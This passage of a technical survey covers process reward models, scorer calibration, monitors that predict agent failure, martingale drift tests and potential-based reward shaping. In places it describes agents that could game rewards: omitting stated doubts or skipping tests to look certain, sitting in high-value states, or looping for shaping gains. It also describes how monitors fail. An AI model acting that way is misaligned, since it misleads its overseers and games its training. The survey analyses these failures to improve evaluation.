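To find out why the searches failed, Yu and colleagues sampled completions of each partial solution and counted it as valid if any of them reached the right answer. In 77–89% of the failed searches, the generator produced a valid partial solution at some step, but the verifier rejected every valid one. Generating more candidates often helped little and sometimes made the selection worse.

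The optimizer's curse explains why the winning scores are too high, but not why the selection should get worse as the pool grows. If each score had an independent random error of the same typical size, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates would on average be better than the highest-scoring of ten. A decline suggests that the verifier badly overrates certain unusual mistakes. A larger pool is more likely to contain a candidate with one of these mistakes, which can then outscore the valid work. The 32 survivors may also share the same early steps, so an error in those steps would ruin them all, while 32 separate samples each start from scratch.

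Relying less on the verifier helped. Yu and colleagues chose candidates at random with higher odds for higher scores, which raised the share of selections that kept a valid candidate by 2 points on grade-school problems and by up to 12 on unfamiliar, harder ones. Finishing each candidate once and scoring only the finished solution also improved selection, by 2 to 6 points. The experiments used small models and didn't test larger verifiers, which might fail less often. The comparison also depends on someone being able to recognize a right answer among the 32. This is possible for code with good tests, but a person who has to submit one unchecked answer still needs a scorer to choose it.

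### Calibrating a process reward model

A process reward model is *calibrated* if the prefixes it scores at 0.7 go on to succeed about 70% of the time. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) compared a leading open reward model's scores with the success rates of sampled continuations and found the scores mostly too high, especially for weak language models and hard problems. Some error is unavoidable because V depends on which model finishes the work, and the scorer reads only the prefix.

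Their correction retrains the scorer's last layer on continuations by the model that will do the work, using 500 problems. It also replaces the single score with several quantiles. For the quantile β, the training loss for a prediction r and an observed success rate p is

β(p − r) if r is too low, and (1 − β)(r − p) if r is too high

With β = 0.1, a prediction that is 0.1 too high adds 0.09 to the loss, while one that is 0.1 too low adds only 0.01. Training therefore lowers the prediction until only about a tenth of the true rates lie below it, which makes it a cautious estimate of V. With β = 0.5, the same loss gives the median.

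Park and colleagues measured the mean squared gap between score and success rate. For one small reasoning model on AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, the gap fell from 0.41 to 0.07, so the typical error fell from about 64 percentage points to 26. For the weakest model it fell from 0.19 to 0.003, but that model solved only 0.4% of the problems at the first try, so a scorer that always predicted failure would do nearly as well.

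Overrating every prefix equally doesn't change the ranking, but it matters a great deal when the scores set a budget. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the number of attempts needed to reach at least one success with probability C is

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up

For C = 0.99, a score of 0.9 means making two attempts. If the true value is 0.2, two attempts give only a 36% chance of success, and reaching 0.99 takes 21.

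The experiments showed a similar effect. When Llama-3.1-8B made 64 attempts at each problem in a standard set and the scorer picked the best, it solved 64.4% of the problems. Budgets based on the original scores allowed barely more than one attempt per problem, and accuracy fell to 46.7%. Budgets based on the calibrated 10% quantile used 36% of the 64 attempts and solved 62.2%. Pessimism is useful here because overestimating leaves a problem unsolved, which is worse than the computing wasted by underestimating.

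Quantile regression can give inconsistent results, such as a 20% quantile below the 10% one, and it provides only the quantiles chosen before training. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) avoids both problems with *optimal transport*, which turns one distribution into another with the least total movement. For numbers on a line, this keeps them in order, matching the lowest with the lowest and the highest with the highest, and so gives valid quantiles at every level. The matching depends on the scorer's internal representation of the prefix, so an easy problem and a hard one can get different corrections for the same score.

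With the scorer that Park and colleagues had mainly used, optimal transport cut the squared error by an average of 44% on the standard problems and 66% on AIME. Their version of quantile regression cut it by 25% and 47%. The test on standard problems included data from the training set, so the AIME result is the better evidence. With a different scorer, optimal transport sometimes increased the error, in one case from 0.14 to 0.22. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't fix a scorer that ranks prefixes badly.

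### Scorers that estimate their own doubt

BetaPRM, which Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, introduced, predicts how reliable its score is as well as the score itself. For each prefix it outputs a mean μ and a concentration κ, which together define a Beta distribution over V. The standard deviation is

σ = √( μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1) )

The concentration acts like a number of trials. Under the uniform prior, attempt B has μ = 0.61 and κ = 18, and attempt C has μ = 0.67 and κ = 6. BetaPRM has to predict μ and κ for a prefix that nobody has tried to continue. It learns from prefixes with 16 continuations each, and training rewards it for giving a high probability to the observed number of successes. Training also penalizes it for predicting a high κ when its μ is far from the observed success rate.

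In the main test, Li and colleagues used the model to choose among 16 solutions to mathematics questions with pictures. They scored each solution by averaging μ over its steps and deducting points for the share of steps with a large σ. Across four versions of the scorer, this raised accuracy by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points over an ordinary process reward model.

They also built a procedure that combines pessimism and optimism. It generates solutions in small batches and stops when the top solution's score minus a margin for uncertainty exceeds every other solution's score plus its own margin. Otherwise, it picks whichever of the others has the highest score plus margin, goes back to a doubtful step in that solution and samples new continuations from there. Compared with always generating 16 solutions, the procedure used 17–34% fewer tokens and was slightly more accurate on all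 four benchmarks.

One of their experiments tests the distinction between chance and ignorance by replacing the learned σ with √(μ(1 − μ)), which measures total uncertainty and so depends only on the score. Accuracy fell in all eight comparisons, and token use rose in seven. The learned κ evidently contains information that the score lacks.

BayesianPRM starts from an account of why scores are wrong. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error into two parts:

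score − V(new) = [score − V(old)] + [V(old) − V(new)]

V(old) is the prefix's value for the policy that produced the training labels, and V(new) is its value for the policy that will finish the work. *PRM uncertainty* is the scorer's own error, the difference between the score and V(old). *Policy uncertainty* is the difference between V(old) and V(new). Suppose a strong model produced the labels and would succeed from some prefix 80% of the time, but a weaker agent will finish the work and would succeed 50% of the time. If the score is 0.85, the total error is 0.35, of which 0.05 comes from the scorer and 0.30 from the change of policy. More training labels from the strong model could remove only the 0.05.

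The method uses an *ensemble*, a group of 20 small scorers that share one language model. A separate network predicts how reliable each member is for the prefix in question and weights it accordingly. A second adjustment then shifts weight toward the members with lower scores:

new weight of member m ∝ old weight × exp( −rₘ / β )

where rₘ is the member's score and β is a *temperature*. Lower temperatures make the shift stronger. With equal weights on scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and a temperature of 0.3, the new weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and the average falls from 0.60 to 0.43. If the members nearly agree, with scores of 0.62, 0.60 and 0.58, the average hardly moves. When disagreement is small, the deduction is roughly the variance of the scores divided by the temperature, so this is an uncertainty penalty in another form.

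The reweighting corrects nothing when all the members share one bias. If the true value is 0.5 and every member gives 0.9, the reweighted score is still 0.9. Qiao and colleagues intend the reweighting to correct for policy uncertainty, but the members are likely to share the error that a change of policy causes, since they all learned from the same strong model's continuations. Their disagreement is therefore a poor measure of how much weaker the new agent is. If the new agent is stronger than the old one, the scores may already be too low, and the deduction lowers them further.

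BayesianPRM still did well in tests. Its mean squared error averaged 0.173 over four benchmarks, compared with 0.209 for an ordinary process reward model and 0.225 for BetaPRM. When choosing among 16 answers, BayesianPRM was right 56.5% of the time, BetaPRM 55.7% and the ordinary model 55.0%. BetaPRM thus chose slightly better answers than the ordinary model, although its probabilities were less accurate.

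Removing the shift toward lower scores reduced BayesianPRM's accuracy by about 0.8 points. Making the shift much too strong, with a temperature of 0.001 instead of 0.05, reduced it by about 0.7 points. On some benchmarks, these effects are no larger than the variation between training runs. The weakest shift worked best on one benchmark, so a single temperature doesn't suit every kind of problem.

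Training the weighting network on continuations by the model that would actually finish the work made a bigger difference to calibration. In a further test by Qiao and colleagues, it reduced the squared error from 0.173 to 0.123. When the policy changes, an evaluator who can run a few hundred continuations with the new agent can measure the bias instead of guessing how much to deduct.

### What penalties favour

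Penalizing uncertainty tends to keep new work from being funded. Suppose a familiar method has succeeded in 30 of 100 trials and nobody has tried a new one. With a uniform prior and a deduction of two standard deviations from the mean, the familiar method scores 0.21 and the new method scores −0.08. Even a success in its first trial would raise the new method only to 0.20. An evaluator who always funds the higher score would never try the new method, so its score would not change and the funding would keep going to the familiar one, despite its 70% failure rate.

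A learned scorer has the same bias, but it is harder to see. The scorer was trained on many examples of ordinary work, so its predictions about such work tend to be confident, and the members of an ensemble tend to agree. The penalty may therefore take almost nothing off the score of a coding agent's standard patch but a lot off attempt C's unusual fix, regardless of which fix is better. A separate budget for testing uncertain work helps, because the same score is then not used to decide both what to rely on and what to learn about.

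A penalty for uncertainty can also reward agents for appearing certain. If the scorer's doubt depends on what the agent records, the agent can gain by leaving out "I haven't tested this" or by skipping a test that might expose a problem. Confident wording misled the judges in Advani's experiments, and penalizing expressed doubt would give agents another reason to use it.

A count of trial continuations is harder to influence, because polished prose doesn't add trials. For the bug fix, the evaluator can record C as "3 successes in 4 trials, mean 0.67, standard deviation 0.18" and keep any deduction in a separate column. Someone deciding what to test next can then see that C needs more trials, which they couldn't tell from a single score of 0.31.

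## Testing the scorer on real agent runs

Published predictors of agent failure often do well on recorded runs, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.94. Much of that performance can come from separating hard tasks from easy ones, so a high AUROC doesn't show that a predictor can identify which runs to stop. Knowing that a task is hard doesn't help an evaluator choose among attempts A, B and C, because all three address the same bug.

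### Comparing runs of the same task

AUROC here is the chance that a failed run gets a higher risk score than a successful one, with ties counting as half. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) uses two tasks from Django, a web framework, to show how misleading AUROC can be. One agent attempted each task ten times, solving the easy one nine times and the hard one once. Suppose a predictor ignores what happened in each run and uses the task's failure rate as the risk score, 0.1 for the easy task and 0.9 for the hard one. Matching each of the ten failures with each of the ten successes gives 100 pairs.

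| Pair | Number | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Failure on the hard task, success on the easy one | 81 | 81 |
| Failure and success on the same task (a tie) | 18 | 9 |
| Failure on the easy task, success on the hard one | 1 | 0 |

The *pooled AUROC*, which uses all the pairs, is 90/100 = 0.90. The *within-task AUROC*, which uses only pairs from the same task, is 0.50, the same as guessing.

With more tasks, same-task pairs almost disappear from the total. If *w* is their share of all pairs, then

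pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC

In the Django example, w is 0.18, but in the study's main collections of runs it was at most 0.0007. In those collections, a scorer that went from guessing to perfection on same-task pairs would raise its pooled AUROC by less than 0.0004.

The largest collection contains 80,036 coding runs by agents built on three Llama models. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained a predictor on the opening turns of these runs and compared it with an "oracle" based only on how often each model failed each task. They calculated their within-task figures among runs by the same model on the same task.

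| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Failure rate only | 0.945 | 0.50 |

The oracle has by far the best pooled score, yet it is useless for deciding which run of a task to stop.

Other early monitors did no better. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained small classifiers to predict an agent's benchmark results from partial runs. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues retested these classifiers on another collection, the pooled AUROC reached 0.72 before the agent had done anything, but the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.45 and 0.52 over the first five steps. Classifiers that used the agent's internal activations averaged about 0.51, and most early monitors in the study scored 0.50 to 0.55 within tasks. There may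 still be a weak early signal. For one model, the activation data could rule out an AUROC of 0.554 or more, but could not rule out 0.53.

The signal was stronger later in runs and for weaker agents. Across 17 models, its within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. A monitor that works on one agent may therefore stop working after an upgrade. Similarly, *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that an agent's stated confidence at the last step predicted the outcome with an average AUROC of 0.85, but early uncertainty did not predict failure.

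A scorer can do much better when it has other attempts at the same task to compare against. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) introduced Precog-RM, which compares a run with earlier successes and failures on that task. Its within-task AUROC reached 0.95, although that was on complete runs with about 33 labeled attempts per task. It needed far fewer attempts than simpler classifiers to reach the same accuracy, so a few finished attempts can be useful.

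The evaluator should cut runs at a fixed step instead of a fixed fraction, because nobody knows during a run when it is 25% complete. One predictor that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt had an AUROC of 0.63 at the 25% mark, but only 0.57 at a fixed step that gave it about as many turns to read. Final length alone gave 0.61, so the fractional cut had leaked information about how long the run would be.

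The test also needs tasks with both successful and failed attempts. If an agent solves a task 90% of the time, two attempts have an 18% chance of including both a success and a failure, and ten attempts have a 65% chance. Running a few dozen tasks repeatedly may therefore be more useful than running several hundred tasks once.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under fixed token budgets to find out how accurate a monitor must be to help. They simulated monitors of different accuracy that could stop a run after five turns, and added them to a policy that already favored tasks with a good chance of success for the tokens they used. On one set of 250 tasks, stopping runs increased the number of solved tasks only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. In another collection, even a perfect monitor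 didn't help until the budget reached 25 million.

Knowing which tasks were hard helped more. With a budget of 2 million tokens, choosing tasks by estimated difficulty and token use solved 162 of 500, compared with 53 when trying them in turn. The comparison somewhat favors the selective policy, because it was given each task's average token use from the recorded runs. Still, it shows that a scorer with a high pooled AUROC can help choose tasks even if it can't choose among runs.

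### Comparing judgments with measured prospects

A within-task AUROC measures how well a scorer ranks runs, but not whether its score drops at the step where a run goes wrong. To find that step, Shen and colleagues resumed agents from many points in the same failed run and plotted the chance of success at each point as a *prefix-value curve*.

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues with tests that check each fix. The main agent used the open model Qwen3.6-27B and had 100 steps per run.

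1. Repeat the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment, and discard the run if any result differs from the record. Of 94 runs, 70 passed this check.
2. Save the state every five steps up to step 50 and every ten after that, and try eight continuations from each saved state with the remaining budget.
3. Where the success rate falls by at least 0.25 between two saved states, test the steps between them to narrow down the fall. Then run more continuations on both sides of the largest fall, up to 32 on each.
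4. Find the *point of no return*, the step from which the upper confidence limit on the chance of success stays below 0.15.
5. Run at least 16 continuations from just before and just after each step that a judge has labeled as the first mistake.

A curve took 331 continuations on average, and the 47 curves for the main agent took 15,576.

In one example that closely resembles attempt A, an agent was fixing a spacing bug in Matplotlib, a plotting library. Of 32 continuations from the end of step 5, 9 succeeded. At step 6, the agent decided that the cause lay in a different class and ran a harmless file search for it. None of the 32 continuations from the end of step 6 succeeded. Three judges put the first mistake at step 17, where the agent first stated the wrong diagnosis in full, and the fourth put it at step 49, a test run that passed.

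The four main judges were language models that read each complete run and marked its earliest mistake. The researchers also gave them ten successful runs without revealing the outcomes. The last column below gives the estimated change in the success rate from restarting each run at the judge's label.

| Judge | Successful runs flagged | Labels where the measured chance did not fall | Effect of restarting there |
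|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8 of 10 | 30 of 46 | −4 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 of 10 | 30 of 46 | −7 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 10 | 21 of 36 | −8 points |
| OpenAI o3 | 3 of 10 | 26 of 34 | −3 points |

The measured chance of success did not fall at 107 of the 162 labels, or 66%. Only seven labels matched the step with the largest fall. The two GPT-6 judges agreed on 52 of 57 runs, but no pair of judges from different generations agreed on more than 21.

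Some of these numbers understate how well the judges did. With 16 continuations on each side, a real fall from 0.30 to 0.25 would go undetected about 45% of the time. Another 43 labels came after the point of no return, when there was little room for a further fall. The location of the "largest fall" is also uncertain, since the full procedure found the exact step only 28% of the time in simulations based on the measured curves. But if most labels had marked steps where the agent lost 20 points or more, many of them should have shown a fall of that size, and only 4 of the 95 distinct steps did.

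An agent can make a real mistake and recover, so flagging a successful run isn't always wrong. But the judges' instructions defined an error as something that contributed to a wrong outcome or prevented a correct solution. A human software engineer who labeled some of the same runs flagged only one of the ten successes. Yet the chance of success didn't fall at five of the ten human labels the researchers could check, so avoiding false alarms doesn't guarantee finding the harmful step.

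In 30 of the 47 failures, the chance of success fell gradually over many steps, and no single step accounted for half the loss. A judge asked for "the first mistake" in such a run has to pick one step from a gradual decline. Shen and colleagues suggest scoring a judge by how much of the run's total loss occurred close to the step it chose. For the best judge, 16% of the loss occurred within one step of its choice, compared with 4% for a random step. GPT-6 Luna, a small model, ranked fourth on this measure but first on agreement with other judges.

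The largest fall typically came 28% of the way through a run, usually before the agent had edited anything. At that point the record contains only ordinary reading and searching, which helps explain why monitors do so badly early in a run. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, asked three language models to rate how relevant each turn was to a failure in five other sets of conversations and agent runs. Only 5–11% of turns got a high rating, and the first of these came on average 59–84% of the way through. The highly rated turns may be symptoms of the failure rather than its causes.

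Shen and colleagues estimated that restarting at the right time would raise success on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%. They defined the right time as the first step at which a fresh run with the remaining budget had at least a ten-point better chance of success than continuing. The estimate assumes that the policy never restarts a run that would have succeeded, which no real controller could guarantee.

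They then carried out 240 real restarts. These succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. The 26% is probably a little low, because choosing steps where continuing looked bad also picks out steps whose estimates were low by chance. A second, weaker agent gained only an estimated five points, because a fresh start was worth less to it. Finding each restart point took far more computing than the restart could save, so the experiment shows how much a good scorer could gain rather than how to run one efficiently.

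The results also cover only a minority of the tasks. The main agent solved 77 of the 150 tasks in all eight attempts and 28 in none. The researchers took their failed runs from the 21 tasks it solved two to six times, because on other tasks a run either has little chance of success to begin with or usually recovers. Curves are therefore most useful for testing a scorer on tasks where the agent is unreliable.

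Someone testing their own scorer doesn't need complete curves. They can pick random prefixes from many runs, try N continuations of each, and compare the score F with the success rate K/N. The average squared difference is

E[(F − K/N)²] = (F − V)² + V(1 − V)/N

The second term is sampling noise, and (K/N)(1 − K/N)/(N − 1) is an unbiased estimate of it. Subtracting that estimate and averaging over many prefixes gives the scorer's own squared error. At eight per prefix, the 331 continuations that Shen and colleagues used for one curve would cover 41 prefixes.

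### Checking forecasts for drift

Running continuations takes a lot of compute, but an evaluator can check some properties of a forecast from recorded scores alone. Suppose a run's score is 0.4, and scores like this one rise to 0.5 on average after the next step. Then 0.4 was too low, because the evaluator could have predicted the rise and raised the score at once. Correct forecasts do not predictably rise or fall on average, which is called the *martingale* property.

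It follows that the total movement of correct forecasts has a fixed average size. Write V₀ for the first forecast, Dₜ for the change at step t, and Y for the outcome, 1 or 0. If the last change takes the forecast to the outcome, then

Y − V₀ = D₁ + D₂ + … + D_T

Now square both sides and take the average. Products of two different changes average zero because, whatever the earlier change was, the later one is zero on average. Only the squares remain:

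E[D₁² + … + D_T²] = E[(Y − V₀)²]

Y is 1 with probability V₀ and 0 otherwise, so the right side is

V₀(1 − V₀)² + (1 − V₀)V₀² = V₀(1 − V₀)

For V₀ = 0.4, the expected sum of squared forecast changes is 0.24. Suppose a test result moves the forecast to 0.7 or 0.1 with equal chance, and the run then ends. The first squared change is 0.3² = 0.09 in either case. The last, from the forecast to the outcome of 0 or 1, averages 0.21 if the forecast was 0.7 and 0.09 if it was 0.1, or 0.15 overall. The expected total is 0.09 + 0.15 = 0.24.

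Augenblick and Rabin's *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021) turned this relationship into a statistical test. In its more general version, the expected sum of squared changes in V equals the expected fall in uncertainty, measured here by V(1 − V). An evaluator can therefore apply the test to forecasts for runs that haven't finished.

The following invented scorers all start at 0.4 and forecast a run 40 times before the outcome.

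| Scorer | Average sum of squared changes |
|---|---|
| Correct forecasts | 0.24 |
| Correct forecasts plus a random error of about 0.1 each time | 1.03 |
| Forecasts that move half as far from 0.4 as they should, when the outcome is clear by the end | 0.12 |
| 0.4 every time until the outcome | 0.24 |

Excess movement means the scorer is noisy or overreacts to new information. Scoring the same prefix several times helps distinguish the two, because noise makes the repeated scores differ. Too little movement suggests the scorer reacts too weakly. The last scorer passes even though it uses no information from the run, so this test can expose bad forecasts but can't show that forecasts are useful.

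People often fail the test. In *How Much Can I Make?*, Brown and Chan (2025) found that people's wage expectations moved about five times as much as their uncertainty fell, and the paper's simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain the gap. According to *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021), people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Most steps in an agent's run are weak evidence, so someone who rescores the run after every step could make dozens of needless changes and still react too little when a decisive test fails.

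Language models have also shown drift in simpler settings. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tested several models on sequences such as coin flips. Their predictions mostly satisfied the martingale property over short stretches but violated it over longer ones. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reduced this drift on multiple-choice questions by training models to avoid it. Neither paper measured drift in models that score agents, but both give reason to check for it.

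The test is easy to misapply. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (2023) points out that the usual direction of change can be predictable even when the average change is zero. A forecast of 0.90 might rise to 0.92 about 97% of the time and otherwise fall to 0.20. The evaluator should therefore average the changes instead of counting rises and falls.

The sample must also include successes and failures in their natural proportions. In failed runs alone, even perfect forecasts fall on average, because they start above zero and end at zero. When the runs cover different tasks, the evaluator should calculate V₀(1 − V₀) for each run before averaging. For one run that starts at 0.1 and another at 0.9, the correct average is 0.09, while applying the formula to their mean forecast of 0.5 would give 0.25.

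A *proper scoring rule* covers what the drift test misses by rewarding forecasts that are both honest and informative. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, apply such a rule to every forecast in a run. Their *trajectory proper score* is

TPS = w₁S(F₁, Y) + w₂S(F₂, Y) + … + w_T S(F_T, Y)

where Fₜ is the forecast at step t and the weights wₜ set how much each step counts. One choice for S is −(F − Y)², which makes higher scores better. If the true chance of success is q, the expected value of this is

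−(F − q)² − q(1 − q)

The evaluator can't change the second term, so the best forecast is F = q. Raghu and colleagues prove that the expected total is best only when the forecast at every step equals the true chance.

AUROC lacks this property because it depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it stays the same if a scorer halves them all. In tests on four benchmarks, recalibrating the forecasts could change the trajectory score substantially with almost no effect on the ranking measures. Another check sorts forecasts into bins and compares the forecasts in each bin with its success rate, but a scorer that gives every run the overall success rate passes perfectly.

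The proof assumes fixed weights, but when runs differ in length, Raghu and colleagues rescale the weights to add up to 1 in each run. This can give a wrong forecast the best expected score. Suppose half the runs from some prefix succeed at step 20 and half fail at step 60. With equal weights within each run, a forecast in a successful run counts three times as much as one in a failed run. The best-scoring forecast at that prefix is then 0.75, although the true chance of success is 0.5. Giving step t the same weight in every run avoids this.

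Another problem is that when a monitor stops a run based on its forecast, the evaluator never sees how the run would have ended. If the evaluator records these runs as failures, the monitor appears to be right every time it stops one. Raghu and colleagues exclude this kind of stopping from their method for handling unfinished runs. To get the missing outcomes, the evaluator can let a random sample of flagged runs finish.

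### Testing the decision itself

Even an accurate scorer can do harm if acting on its scores disrupts runs that would have succeeded. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic to predict failure from an agent's steps. It had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it wasn't trained on. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or added a warning to the record. It could intervene up to three times per run.

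The table shows success rates in percent without the critic and with the best of four versions of the intervention. HotPotQA contains questions that require several facts, GAIA contains varied assistant tasks, and ALFWorld contains simulated household chores.

| Agent's model | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 → 54.7 | 18.9 → 14.5 | 5.8 → 8.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 → 70.3 | 34.4 → 31.1 | 14.7 → 15.8 |
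| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 → 38.5 | 46.7 → 16.7 | 16.1 → 16.6 |

No version improved results on HotPotQA or GAIA, and MiniMax-M2.1 lost more than 25 points on both. The AUROC of 0.94 is pooled, so it may partly reflect task difficulty. But Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even perfect prediction would have added at most four to eight points, because agents often handled the interruption badly.

They describe the result with three rates. Let *p* be the share of tasks that the agent fails without intervention, *r* the share of those failures that become successes with it, and *d* the share of the original successes that become failures. Then

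change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

The change is positive when p is greater than d/(r + d). In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, r was 12% and d was 56%, so intervention would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, for which the formula gives a gain of about 4.5 points. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best version gained 2.8 points.

The formula is simple arithmetic, and the useful step is measuring its rates in a small pilot before using the monitor everywhere. But an agent that chooses its steps partly at random will solve some tasks on a second attempt that it failed on the first, and fail some that it solved, even if nobody intervenes, so some of the 56% "disruption" on ALFWorld is probably due to chance. The change in the success rate is still a fair measure, but because only about one run in ten succeeds, a pilot of 50 tasks gives only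 a rough estimate of d.

Several other systems report good results from early prediction, but they use it for different decisions.

| System | What a confident prediction triggers | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| EarlyEval | The benchmark run stops, and the prediction becomes its result | 13–26% fewer steps; 89–97% of predictions correct |
| Precog-RM, in training | The practice run stops, and the prediction becomes its reward | 47% less computing; final success rate 31.9%, compared with 35.0% |
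| PrefixGuard | A warning, with no further action | Warnings on 56–93% of failed runs |

Shi and colleagues designed EarlyEval to make benchmarks cheaper, so it doesn't need to make failing runs succeed. On SWE-bench Verified, it stopped about 35% of runs and changed each agent's measured success rate by 1.1 percentage points on average. The ranking of 16 agents hardly changed. EarlyEval can legitimately use task difficulty for this purpose, so its poor within-task result isn't a fatal objection. But its classifiers learn from older agents, so if a new agent can solve a task that nearly all of them failed, EarlyEval might stop the run and record a failure.

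Gill and colleagues also measured how well a version of Precog-RM predicts the outcomes of unfinished runs. With a 90% confidence threshold, it stopped 45% of customer-service runs and was right about 84% of those, saving 20% of all steps. On software tool-calling tests, it stopped 37% of runs and was right about 90% of those, saving 16% of steps. On medical diagnosis tasks, its predictions were close to chance at every threshold. The training result in the table comes from the most efficient setting whose average stayed within one standard deviation of ordinary training. The model's success rate was 20.8% before training, so this setting kept 78% of the improvement from ordinary training.

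*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network of the same name that warns of coming failure, and tests it on four benchmarks. The researchers set its threshold to aim for false alarms on 10% of successful runs. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how often the agent fails. If an agent succeeds on 90 of 100 runs, there would be about nine false alarms and six to nine correct warnings. Stopping every flagged run would then lose roughly one success for each failure it cut short. A quick check by a person after each warning might still be worthwhile. The researchers measured only the warnings, so the effect of acting on them is unknown.

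The most direct test is a randomized trial in which, each time the monitor would intervene, the system randomly either intervenes or lets the run continue, with equal odds. The evaluator then compares the two groups' success rates and costs. This tests the scorer, the threshold and the intervention together. If about half the flagged runs would succeed without help, reliably detecting a ten-point change in the success rate takes almost 400 flagged runs in each group. A pilot of 50 tasks can reveal a severe failure like the one with MiniMax-M2.1, but it is too small to detect a small gain reliably.

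For the bug fix, the evaluator can restore the files and try both options, so the coin is unnecessary. Attempt A has already succeeded in 3 of 16 continuations. Sixteen fresh runs with the same remaining budget would give the success rate for restarting. If ten of them succeeded, the evaluator should abandon A, whatever its score.

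## Turning scores into training rewards

Suppose two runs of a coding agent get a score after every step, and each score is the true probability that the run will succeed. Both runs start at 0.4. Run X rises to 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, and succeeds. Run Y rises to 0.5, then spends eleven steps at 0.8, and fails. Y's scores were still correct, since one in five runs with a score of 0.8 should fail.

| What each step earns | Run X | Run Y |
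|---|---|---|
| The value after the step | 0.5 + 0.8 + 1.0 = 2.3 | 0.5 + 11 × 0.8 + 0 = 9.3 |
| The change in value | 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.1 + 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.4 |

Rewarding an agent with the value at each step would teach it to reach a promising position and stay there. Each value already counts the whole eventual success, so adding the values counts the same success many times. Averaging them instead gives 0.77 for X and 0.72 for Y, a small difference even though X succeeds and Y fails. Rewarding the change in value at each step gives a total equal to the outcome minus the starting value, so Y loses all its gains when it fails.

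### Potential-based shaping

Paying for changes is a special case of *potential-based shaping*. A *potential*, Φ, is any function that assigns a number to each prefix. Shaping keeps the ordinary reward and adds a payment to each step:

F = γΦ(h′) − Φ(h)

where h is the prefix before the step, h′ is the prefix after it, and γ is the weight that a reward loses or keeps for each step of delay (γ = 1 means that later rewards count in full). Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that these payments leave the best policies unchanged, however bad the potential is. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews the theorem and its later extensions.

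The proof adds up the payments over a run of T steps:

[γΦ(h₁) − Φ(h₀)] + γ[γΦ(h₂) − Φ(h₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(h_T) − Φ(h₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the last potential is zero, only −Φ(h₀) remains. The agent can't change where it starts, so shaping shifts the average reward of every policy by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. With Φ = V and γ = 1, shaping gives both X and Y a total of −0.4. The ordinary reward adds 1 for X's success and nothing for Y, which gives the totals of 0.6 and −0.4 in the table.

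The potential has to be zero at the end of every run, including one that runs out of budget. Suppose Y reaches its limit just before it fails, while its value is still 0.8. If that last potential stays in place, Y receives 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 for work it never finished. Setting the last potential to zero makes the total −0.4. A successful run also loses its potential at the end, but it still receives the ordinary reward for succeeding.

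The γ in the formula must also match the one the agent uses to discount its rewards. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 moves back and forth between positions with potentials of 0 and 1. If the rewards were plain differences in potential, it would receive 1 and then −1. The second reward counts for only 0.9 as much because it comes a step later, so the agent would gain 0.1 from each round trip and could keep going back and forth forever. With γ in the formula, the rewards are 0.9 and −1, and the round trip is worth 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.

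A scorer may improve during training, which changes the potential. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee still holds if each shaping reward uses the old position's potential as computed when the agent left it and the new position's potential as computed when the agent arrived. Bahrpeyma warns that the guarantee can fail when training reuses old steps and recomputes only one of the two potentials.

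The theorem guarantees that adding a potential doesn't change which policy is best, but a misleading potential can still slow learning. The guarantee makes it possible to use a scorer that is too unreliable to be the reward itself. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) had a small model compare pairs of camera images and pick the one closer to the robot's goal. They trained a score on these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. An earlier system had used such a score directly as the reward. Müller and Kudenko instead used it as a potential, which suits it because choosing between two snapshots means forecasting what will happen next. They kept the potential between 0 and 0.9 and set it to zero at the end. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, so the step that reaches it always gives a total of at least 0.1. The method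 sped up learning in simulated robot-arm tasks despite errors in the labels, and more accurate labels helped more.

### What agents have learned from other rewards

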